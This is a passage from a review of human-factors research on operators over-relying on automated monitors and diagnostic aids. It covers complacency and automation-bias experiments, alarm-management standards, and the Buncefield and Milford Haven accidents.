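| New, one-tenth of the misses | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| New, half the misses | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |

If the monitor misses one-tenth as many faults, the plant is better off, even though its technicians have become much worse at catching the monitor's errors. If it misses half as many, uncaught faults rise by three-quarters, though the supplier could still truthfully say that its product halves missed faults.

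The number of uncaught faults equals the system's misses multiplied by the share of them that people fail to catch. That share has risen from 20% to 70%, so the new system has to cut misses to less than 20/70 of the old number, or about 2.9 a year, to reduce uncaught faults. If it cuts misses by less than 71%, more faults go uncaught than before.

These figures are invented, and a plant would struggle to replace them with its own. The catch rate is particularly hard to measure because faults that everyone overlooks seldom enter the records. The old rate may also be unknown if nobody recorded which faults technicians found unaided before the new monitor arrived. The calculation also treats all faults alike. If the faults the new monitor misses are mostly unfamiliar ones that people also struggle to recognise, the catch rate could fall without any complacency.

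### Dekker's charge: complacency as a folk concept

Moray accepted that complacency could exist and asked for a proper measure of it, but Sidney Dekker, a researcher on safety and human error, questioned the concept itself. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that complacency is one of several everyday notions that sound like explanations but only rename what happened. When an operator misses a failure, an investigator may blame complacency, then cite the missed failure as evidence that the operator was complacent.

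Dekker and Hollnagel also object that writers explain complacency by substituting other broad terms, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking it down into anything measurable. The 1970s definition from NASA's aviation incident reporting system, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, is open to this criticism. It describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An analyst reading an incident report cannot observe a pilot's self-satisfaction, and would probably not look for it if nothing had gone wrong.

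Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers measure complacency separately from its results. An eye tracker records how often someone looks at the gauges, whether or not a fault occurs, and researchers can compare this with a standard from a model. Predictions about complacency can also fail, which could not happen if it were just another name for missed faults. Thackray and Touchstone did not find the expected misses, and the effect disappeared when people had only one task.

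This answer is convincing for the laboratory but less so for accident investigations, which seldom have eye-tracking data or an agreed rate of checking. Merritt and colleagues also find it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from errors, and note that other researchers would compare monitoring with an optimal rate. When a bearing fails without an alert, investigators who blame the technician's complacency add nothing unless they also report how often the technician should have checked that pump, how often they did, and what else they had to do that week.

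### Does more automation make the failures worse?

Nearly all the experiments so far used simple simulations, and few tested professional plant operators. The best evidence on these operators comes from a related debate over the degree of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage of a task, or if it takes over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

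The main hypothesis, known as the lumberjack effect, is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails, because people have lost track of what is going on. The name refers to the fact that a tall tree falls with more force than a short one. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares working automation to a standing tree and failing automation to a falling one.

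In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and correlated the ranks with performance. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average correlation with performance was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed. The correlation with situation awareness, or how well people knew the state of the system, was −0.29. Workload tended to fall as automation increased, but the results were inconsistent across experiments.

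One result favours alert-only design. The trade-off was strongest when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, a step that a strict alert-only system does not take. In the experiments that included this step, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The second figure is weak evidence, since it seems to come from only two experiments. The result also compares degrees of automation, so it does not rule out complacency among people who receive only alerts, as the air traffic controllers did.

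The meta-analysis had other limits. Most participants were students. The researchers could not obtain effect sizes from most experiments, so they ranked conditions by whether the differences were statistically significant, a method that often misses real differences when experiments are small.

### Nuclear operators and the dispute that followed

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and plant. The crews followed computerised procedures at four degrees of automation, from doing the steps by hand to having the software do most of them.

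In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was expected to isolate the relief valve by closing a separate block valve. A further disturbance followed, such as a leak or an electrical failure, and then an automatic reactor shutdown, so the stuck valve caused trouble again each time the relief system operated.

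Crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse, and their workload did not differ significantly. Their measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex plants. They had already expressed doubts in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*.

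Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant broke while the software guiding the crews kept working. They argued that in a proper test the software would have suggested a wrong step, become unavailable, or failed to mention a critical condition. More capable software that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.

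Wickens and colleagues also criticised how the study measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that the study had no measure of normal performance and possibly too few crews to detect a difference. They also noted that the operators reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

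Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To address the question of sample size, they added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they considered. They again found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They gave less weight to the operators' own ratings, which could reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation.

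The larger sample answers the statistical objection fairly well, but it doesn't address the objection that matters most for complacency. The software never failed, so no crew went without a fault alert they were relying on. The crews also met a stuck valve in scenario after scenario, so they had good reason to expect trouble. The study is good evidence that more automation need not make professional crews worse at handling plant faults, but weak evidence about whether they would notice a missing alert.

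In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that defining failure very narrowly or very broadly makes it hard to say what a theory of human performance explains. They use three aviation events to show that automation can fail without simply stopping. In one kind of case, a component breaks, the automation does not detect it, and the software keeps working towards its usual goals. A burst detector that keeps processing readings from a frozen flow meter fails in this way. Under the broader definition, the stuck valve looks more like a failure of the automated procedure, which could not continue past it, but this still differs from false reassurance.

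The article drew fifteen commentaries, and none defended the standard laboratory practice of making automation fail suddenly and without explanation. Some critics still rejected the nuclear results. One complaint about the laboratory work is that participants usually get a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. Operators at work can also learn the conditions in which it fails. A water-utility operator who knows that the burst detector is unreliable after a valve change can check those districts closely and leave the others alone, and an experiment with random failures would never show this skill.

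Evidence from other complex settings is mixed. In a study of railway signalling, *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. These findings are closer to the nuclear result than to the lumberjack effect, but a train disruption, like a stuck valve, is a problem in the process and not necessarily a failure of the automation.

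Research on cars is closer to the original complacency experiments, because drivers using partial automation have to supervise a system that does most of the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) ran a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because individual studies disagreed. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, while others did not. Unlike these drivers, plant operators have other assigned duties that require them to look away from the automated process, which makes it harder to decide how much looking away is too much.

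## Automation bias: acting on a wrong alert or diagnosis

A monitor can miss a fault and give the operator no warning, or it can give a wrong alert or diagnosis that prompts the wrong action, such as replacing a sound bearing while a loose coupling keeps shaking the pump. In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka traced both problems to automation bias, in which people use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves.

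An operator makes an omission error by failing to act on a fault because the system did not report it, and a commission error by acting on a wrong alert, diagnosis or recommendation. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) uses Meyer's terms to attribute omission errors to undue reliance on silence and commission errors to undue compliance with a warning.

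Automation bias overlaps with complacency. A technician who overlooks a failing bearing because the monitor gave no alert has made an omission error, much like the people who missed gauge faults in the 1993 monitoring experiment. A commission error can also come from not looking, as when a technician orders a new bearing without opening the vibration trend. But the technician may open the trend, see that it does not fit a cracked bearing, and order the part anyway because the software is usually right. This is bias in the strict sense, and making the trend easier to open would not prevent it, because the technician already saw the evidence and gave the software more weight.

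### Early experiments with students and pilots

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced events on the gauges and map and told them what to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

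Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that the aid was infallible does not explain their behavior. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

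The aid still improved performance overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 without it. But the aid was right on 88 events, so students using it did hardly better than the aid would have done alone. This weakens the argument that a human decision-maker will catch the system's errors. The students could have caught them, because the correct information was on the same screen, but a wrong button press in a laboratory has none of the consequences of stopping a real pump.

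Professional pilots have made commission errors too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes a 1998 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning. Fire is a special case, though, because if the warning is real, stopping to check may do far more harm than an unnecessary shutdown. By the cost rule for alerts, a pilot should therefore act on a fairly small probability of fire. Pilots also learn some of this obedience in training. Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from the collision-avoidance system as genuine. A technician warned about a bearing that has weeks left has much less reason to act before checking.

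Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) experiment on aircraft icing, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), offers a closer parallel to a diagnosis. One aid told pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was accurate, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that it was mistaken. The aid that recommended a response did more harm, which favours systems that stop at the diagnosis, but the diagnosis alone also did some harm.

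### Cancers that the software did not mark

Breast screening provides evidence of automation bias among professionals doing work close to their ordinary jobs. Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) that may need a closer look. The clinician who reads the image decides whether to recall the patient for tests, so the software is an alert-only system.

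In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer. They chose the cases so that the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. The readers recalled 52% of the cancer cases for further tests. Because the cases might have been hard, the researchers also showed them to 19 other readers without the software. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, these readers detected 46% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, compared with 21% for the readers who used the software.

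The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Of the 20 readers with the software, 12 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. This difference in training should, if anything, have helped the group with the software, which did worse.

The readers' previous experience with the software matters more for interpreting the result. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, in which it missed roughly a third of the cancers. Here it missed two-thirds, and the researchers tried to keep the readers from noticing. The readers' habits therefore suited a better system than the one they now had, as a technician's would if a monitor had drifted. The software also marked about three-quarters of the healthy cases, so an image with no marks was unusual and may have looked especially safe.

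It would be easy to call these readers complacent, but in their 2009 paper Alberdi and colleagues argue that such omission errors can occur without complacency, and even among readers who say they mistrust the tool. They suggest three ways this could happen:

- The reader spends so much time dismissing false marks that the search for unmarked cancers suffers.
- The reader treats the absence of a mark as evidence of health, although the designers meant the marks only as prompts to look.
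- The reader starts to demand stronger signs before recalling a patient whose image has no mark.

Before a water utility installs a burst detector, a control-room operator who sees a slightly raised night inflow might send a crew to be safe. Once the detector is running and has raised no alert, the same operator may look at the same inflow just as carefully and decide to wait.

More recent evidence also shows that experience gives limited protection. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which wrong AI advice made mammogram readers at every level of experience less accurate.

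### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated control room

The experiments most similar to work in a process plant come from a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Occasionally a valve stuck or leaked, or a sensor failed, and an alarm came on and an aid diagnosed the fault. The student then had to order the right repair and, in most versions, keep the system stable by hand during the one-minute repair. If the student ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed on. Meanwhile, the student also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

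The design measures complacency unusually directly. Each tank level, flow rate and history graph stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer logged every reading the student opened between the alarm and the repair order. The researchers compared these readings with the ones a proper check required. In the 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues worked out that the simplest diagnoses needed two readings and those of medium difficulty needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two test adjustments to the system, to rule out another fault with the same symptoms. Defining the required checks meets Moray's demand that researchers establish how much checking is right before they call anyone complacent.

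In the first 2012 experiment, the students spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning to find and manage the faults by hand, and passed a written test. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Three groups of 14 then worked with different aids, and a fourth group of 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

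Two earlier experiments and a later one used much the same task. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey published one of the earlier experiments in 2008, and Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported the other that year in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*.

| Experiment | Students | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner, Hueper and Manzey | 24 | 21% |
| Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey | 23 | 74% |
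| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 43% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, aid had never failed before | 44 | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, aid had failed once before | 44 | 5% |

The 74% comes from the original paper, which excluded one student for ignoring instructions. The later review reports the result as 18 of 24. Either way, the shares vary too much to give a typical rate of commission errors, even for one task in one laboratory. Differences in checking may explain some of the variation. The students in the 74% experiment opened only about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, while those in the first 2012 experiment opened about 93% of the necessary ones. These measures differ slightly because the 2012 one left out readings that were useful but not essential.

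In the 74% experiment, the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for the earlier, correct diagnoses, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. If a plant knew which readings a proper check required, it could in principle identify operators who were checking too few of them before the software made a mistake.

The first 2012 experiment compared three aids. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed. The wrong diagnosis misled 6, 7 and 5 of the 14 students in each group, respectively, so removing the aid's power to act gave no visible protection. A moderate difference could have gone unnoticed in groups this small. The aid that acted on confirmation made students hastier. They ordered a repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 in the other two groups,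 although all three groups had received the same diagnosis. They also skipped more of the test adjustments with the hardest faults. One-click approval of a maintenance recommendation could make operators hastier too.

Even with these errors, the aid was worth having if it was right often enough. Students without an aid diagnosed about 91% of the ordinary faults correctly. Students with one got nearly all of them right when the aid was right. When it was wrong, 24 of the 42 (57%) did not follow it, and suppose that they all went on to find the right repair. If the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, it improves accuracy when

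*r* + 0.57(1 − *r*) > 0.91

This holds when *r* is above about 79%. If 74% of people followed wrong diagnoses, as in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid would have to be right about 88% of the time. The calculation is rough because people would presumably become warier of an aid that failed this often, and it leaves out the time the aid saved. It also counts all mistakes equally, but a plant may lose much more from one wrong repair to a critical pump than it gains from several quick repairs elsewhere.

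### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first 2012 experiment, only 7 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid's diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had kept up the routine of checking without taking in what they saw. According to the log, these students spent the same time on each reading as they had on earlier faults. Students who caught the error spent longer than before, as people do when something does not add up. Students who noticed the contradiction but sided with the machine would probably have slowed down too.

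The second experiment tested this with 88 students. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reported the experiment first and adds that every student had to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing and managing faults by hand, so a lack of skill is an unlikely cause. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another.

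Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one of the eleven knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

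On this evidence, bias in the strict sense was rare, and most commission errors came from failures of attention. But the conclusion that students looked at the information without taking it in depends on very few people, who were questioned after they had made their decision. The three who misreported the nitrogen flow may have read it correctly and then remembered it in a way that suited their decision. Or they may have seen what the diagnosis led them to expect, which is not quite the same as paying no attention. Manzey and colleagues consider this kind of confirmation bias unlikely because the students were well trained and the contradiction was unambiguous.

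Whichever explanation is right, a record that someone opened the evidence does not prove that they used it. Suppose a plant requires its technicians to open the vibration trend before they approve a repair, and its software logs each opening. The log would show that all 11 students who checked everything and still ordered the wrong repair had followed the rule.

### Warnings, instructions and practice with failures

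Everyone in these experiments knew the aid could be wrong, so a general warning is not enough. Skitka tested more specific instructions in a second flight experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
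| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about the errors themselves had a statistically significant effect. It reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, but did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made no difference to either type of error. Adding a second person made no difference either, although that person also had a stack of multiplication problems to solve and could not press the buttons.

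Experiencing an aid's failure seems to reduce over-reliance more than hearing about it, but the effect is specific to the kind of failure. Bahner and colleagues let half of their students practise with an aid that missed two of ten faults, while the rest practised with a perfect aid and were only warned that it could fail. The students who had experienced misses later opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 in the other group. When the aid missed its first fault in the main session, 18% of them failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. By the second miss, the rates were almost equal, at 18% and 22%, because the others had learned from the first.

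Practice with missed alarms did not improve how students handled diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and they followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often. Earlier work by the same research team had found the reverse pattern. Students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. Students who made an omission error were also no more likely than the others to make a commission error, though a sample of 23 could easily be too small to show a link.

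Technicians would therefore learn about some AI errors more than others through ordinary plant work. Frequent false alarms give them practice in doubting alerts, but they hear about a wrong diagnosis only if the repair crew reports what it found. They are least likely to learn about missed faults, which would teach them to check equipment even when there is no alert.

One wrong diagnosis can make people check an aid more thoroughly afterwards, at least within a session. In the second 2012 experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start. When the aid gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 whose aid had not failed before. In the longer sessions, students with an early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92%. The early failure also lowered students' trust in the aid. Their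 trust rose again over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking thoroughly.

Reichenbach and colleagues had expected people to check less and less as correct diagnoses accumulated, because each one would raise trust and skipping a check usually does no harm. They expected a failure to have the opposite, stronger effect. The results support the second prediction better than the first. Among students who had seen no failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only 3 of 22 did so after twenty. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the danger grew with more correct diagnoses.

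The longest sessions lasted about two hours, whereas a technician may use the same software for years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects that develop over months of real work may look different in an experiment that lasts an afternoon. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students still followed wrong diagnoses after seeing the aid fail. But a fall from 20% to 5% would still be valuable in a plant if it lasted.

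### When a language model writes the diagnosis

The aid in the life-support experiments named a fault and left the student to look up the readings. A language model can instead write a paragraph saying, for example, that the pump bearing's outer ring has probably cracked, that vibration at the matching frequency has doubled since Monday, and that a similar pump failed this way last year.

A written explanation could make a wrong diagnosis easier to catch, because the technician can look up each detail. If it says vibration has risen since Monday and the trend shows no change, the explanation is wrong and the diagnosis is doubtful. But it could also make the error harder to catch, because it contains what appears to be the evidence, and a technician may feel that reading it amounts to a check. If the model has invented the rise in vibration, the technician can find out only by looking at the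 original trend. Even then they may miss the error, as did the students who looked at the original readings without taking them in.

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared a language-model chat with a conventional dashboard in a manufacturing scenario. They assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to one or the other and gave each three tasks of increasing complexity. People using the chat found the work less demanding overall and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither group was consistently more accurate. Participants' self-rated data skills did not reliably change the results.

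Figliè and colleagues measured intended reliance, meaning how willing people said they were to depend on the chat for further decisions. They did not measure how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice. The participants did not prefer the chat as the sole basis for later decisions, which might suggest that people in industry are already wary of language models, but stated attitudes can be a poor guide to what people do. In Skitka's first experiment, students underestimated the aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The chat also answered people's questions, whereas operators receive a diagnosis attached to an alert without asking for it and must then make a decision.

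Figliè and colleagues cite work by Wright and colleagues (2016) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) that links more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance. They also cite several studies that link over-reliance to harder tasks. A model-written diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault is a concern because it could combine an elaborate explanation with a hard task. However, the 2016 work predates today's language models, and a longer explanation is not necessarily more persuasive.

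The life-support method would suit a direct test with two groups of technicians. One group would receive a bare fault name and the other a paragraph written by a language model, and both could open the original readings. After a run of correct diagnoses, both would receive the same wrong one. The log would record which readings each technician opened, and a few questions straight afterwards would test what they had taken in. Figliè and colleagues list several ways to judge the outcome, such as whether people accept advice more often than the system is right. If technicians accepted 95% of the model's correct diagnoses and 90% of its wrong ones, they would barely be distinguishing between the two.

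## Factories and process plants

Some control rooms already have software that explains faults to operators in ordinary language. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) describes the company's Ovation Virtual Advisor, which answers questions from manuals and system history. It also raises alerts unprompted, summarises possible causes and recommends remedies, but does not change the control logic. Emerson's examples of anomalies are in the control system's own computers, such as a workstation short of memory, which are simpler to diagnose than a fault in a pump. Emerson says users can see the evidence behind an answer, but gives no figures for how often the answers are wrong.

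Predictive maintenance is a more established use. O'Donncha and colleagues, for example, studied a deployment at 14 sites. Error rates from working plants are scarce here too. The closest to a general figure is still Löwenmark and colleagues' unsourced estimate that fewer than a fifth of alarms are informative.

In inspection, software examines every product and a person checks the ones it flags. Audi announced in 2023 that its Neckarsulm plant was using AI to analyse ultrasound readings from about 1.5 million spot welds on 300 cars each shift, where staff had previously checked a sample. The system covers far more welds, but these figures don't show how accurately it identifies bad ones. If the software passes a bad weld, a person will find it only if the plant still checks some welds at random.

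### How many alarms one operator can handle

Process plants have used a simpler alert-only technology, the ordinary alarm, for decades and have learned a lot about how it fails. Most plants measure their alarm systems against ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the figures from both for large plants with a central control room.

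| Measure for one operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for about a day or longer) | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the problem, act and see the reading start to recover before the next alarm. It still adds up to 72 alarms in a twelve-hour shift. An alarm flood begins when more than ten arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

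Many plants have found these targets hard to meet. Honeywell (2005) surveyed 37 consoles and found that about a third met the target in normal running. Only two came close to meeting the limit of ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The survey is old and Honeywell sells alarm-management products, but the pattern is believable because one broken component can push dozens of readings past their limits at once. The IChemE Safety Centre also says that operators hardly need alarms while the plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset.

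AI alerts alone could use up the whole allowance. Suppose the hypothetical pump monitor checks 500 machines once an hour. At 244 alerts per 10,000 checks, it would send about 293 a day, or two every ten minutes. More than four in five would be false. If the plant sent these alerts to the control room, its alarm rate would be on the edge of "poor" even without any process alarms.

All these measures count alarms that sounded. A level gauge stuck at a safe value sends no alarms, so it slightly improves a plant's figures.

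### Justifying alarms one by one

Plants reduce the load through alarm rationalisation, in which a team, normally of both engineers and operators, reviews each alarm and records the reason for it. For a high level in a tank, they would ask what could cause it, what would happen if nobody acted, what the operator should do, and how long that would take. If the operator has nothing to do, the signal should not be an alarm. The answers also determine each alarm's priority. The guidance suggests that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, since a high-priority alarm does not stand out if most alarms have the same label.

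A conventional alarm is fairly easy to justify because it refers to one reading. An AI alert that describes a compressor's behaviour only as "anomalous" is much harder to justify, because the cause could be a worn valve, a loose sensor or a change of product, each of which needs a different response. The only instruction the team can write for the operator is to investigate. It may therefore be better to send the alert to an engineer, who has time to investigate, than to the person running the process.

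A full review is a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants with reasonable alarm figures start with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most often without need. It also suggests replaying the past month or year of records to see how many alarms the proposed changes would have removed. A replay gives a good estimate of the operator's future load, but plants also need to check whether any removed alarm was the first sign of a real fault. Otherwise a plant could meet its targets by raising thresholds until the alarms stopped.

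### How much safety credit a person can earn

Engineers formally count some alarms among a plant's safeguards. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often an accident would happen with no safeguards, then divide by a risk reduction factor for each independent safeguard. For an operator who answers an alarm, they usually allow a factor of about 10, which assumes that the alarm and the operator together fail at most one time in ten. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, also limits the factor to 10 for a safeguard that runs through the plant's ordinary control system.

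Suppose that, without safeguards, a tank would overflow once in ten years. An operator with an alarm reduces this to once in 100 years, and an automatic shut-off with a factor of 100 reduces it to once in 10,000. The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently, so engineers attach conditions to the operator's credit:

- The alarm must not depend on the component whose failure starts the accident, or on another safeguard that the analysis also counts.
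- The operator must have a specific action to take, and be able to take it.
- There must be enough time to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act, and for the process to respond.
- The plant must train the operator and test the alarm regularly.
- The operator must be able to pick the alarm out from the others.

The IChemE Safety Centre also says that a plant's risk studies should include any new or changed credit for an operator's response, with reasoning that matches the alarm review.

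An AI alert would be unlikely to achieve the full factor of 10. The hypothetical pump monitor detects 90% of faults, so it would reach that factor only if the operator responded correctly to every alert. If the operator failed to deal with one real alert in ten, the monitor and operator together would stop 81% of faults, a factor of about 5. If false alarms led the operator to ignore 40% of alerts, that share would fall to 54%, a factor of about 2. With an operator who fails one time in twenty, the monitor would have to detect nearly 95% of faults to reach a factor of 10.

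The calculation can also go out of date. If it counts a daily inspection round as a separate safeguard and technicians later stop doing it, the plant's documents still list a safeguard that no longer exists.

### Buncefield: a gauge that stuck

The Buncefield oil depot, north of London, had two safeguards against overfilling Tank 912. A gauge showed operators the level and had three alarms, and an independent switch was meant to stop the filling automatically. Both failed on the night of 10 December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the British regulators of major-hazard sites, describes the sequence of events.

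Petrol began flowing into the tank at 18:50. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the level on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank went on filling. All three of the gauge's alarms used that reading, so none could sound. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractor who installed it seems to have thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, and left it off. Petrol began to spill from the tank at 05:37. The vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

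The displayed tank level stayed flat for two and a half hours in the middle of a delivery. A supervisor who compared it with the reading an hour earlier could have seen that something was wrong. The investigators say the supervisor had no warning because of a "practice of working to alarms" in the control room, where staff took the absence of an alarm to mean that all was well. Staff had reason to doubt that assumption, since the gauge had stuck intermittently after the tank's service that August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor had dealt with the problem effectively.

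The gauging system had a feature that might have exposed the fault. Operators could enter the movement they expected in a tank, and the system could raise an alarm if the level didn't match. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the feature was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and operators had not been using it as intended.

Buncefield is good evidence that a control room can come to depend on alarms, but it does not show whether the supervisor monitored too little. Control-room staff had little control over the flow and timing of two of the three pipelines that fed the site. Throughput had grown, and head office gave too little engineering support. With that workload, working to alarms may have been the only practical way to run the depot, much as Moray would argue. There is also no record of the nights when a supervisor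 noticed a stuck gauge in time, because nobody investigates those.

The judge who sentenced the companies described a "more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety" among the defendants, according to the report's foreword. This was a judgement about how organisations managed their equipment, not about the kind of complacency that psychologists measure.

### Milford Haven: too many alarms to use

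Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had the opposite problem. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the plant. The outlet valve of a process vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into the vessel. The excess eventually escaped into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas and could not handle so much liquid. About five hours after the storm, a pipe there broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

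The investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion. That is an average of one every 2.3 seconds. Even if the operators shared the alarms equally, each received them at about 13 times the rate that now defines an alarm flood. Priority levels were little help, because about 87% of the plant's alarms were high priority.

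An operator in this position can neither comply with the alarms nor rely on their absence. Both operators still had full formal authority over the plant, but they lacked the time to use it. The valve display is the part of the accident most relevant to over-reliance, because it gave false reassurance about the component causing the trouble. Even so, operators normally believe valve indicators, and these two could have discovered the error only by comparing the display with flows and levels elsewhere.

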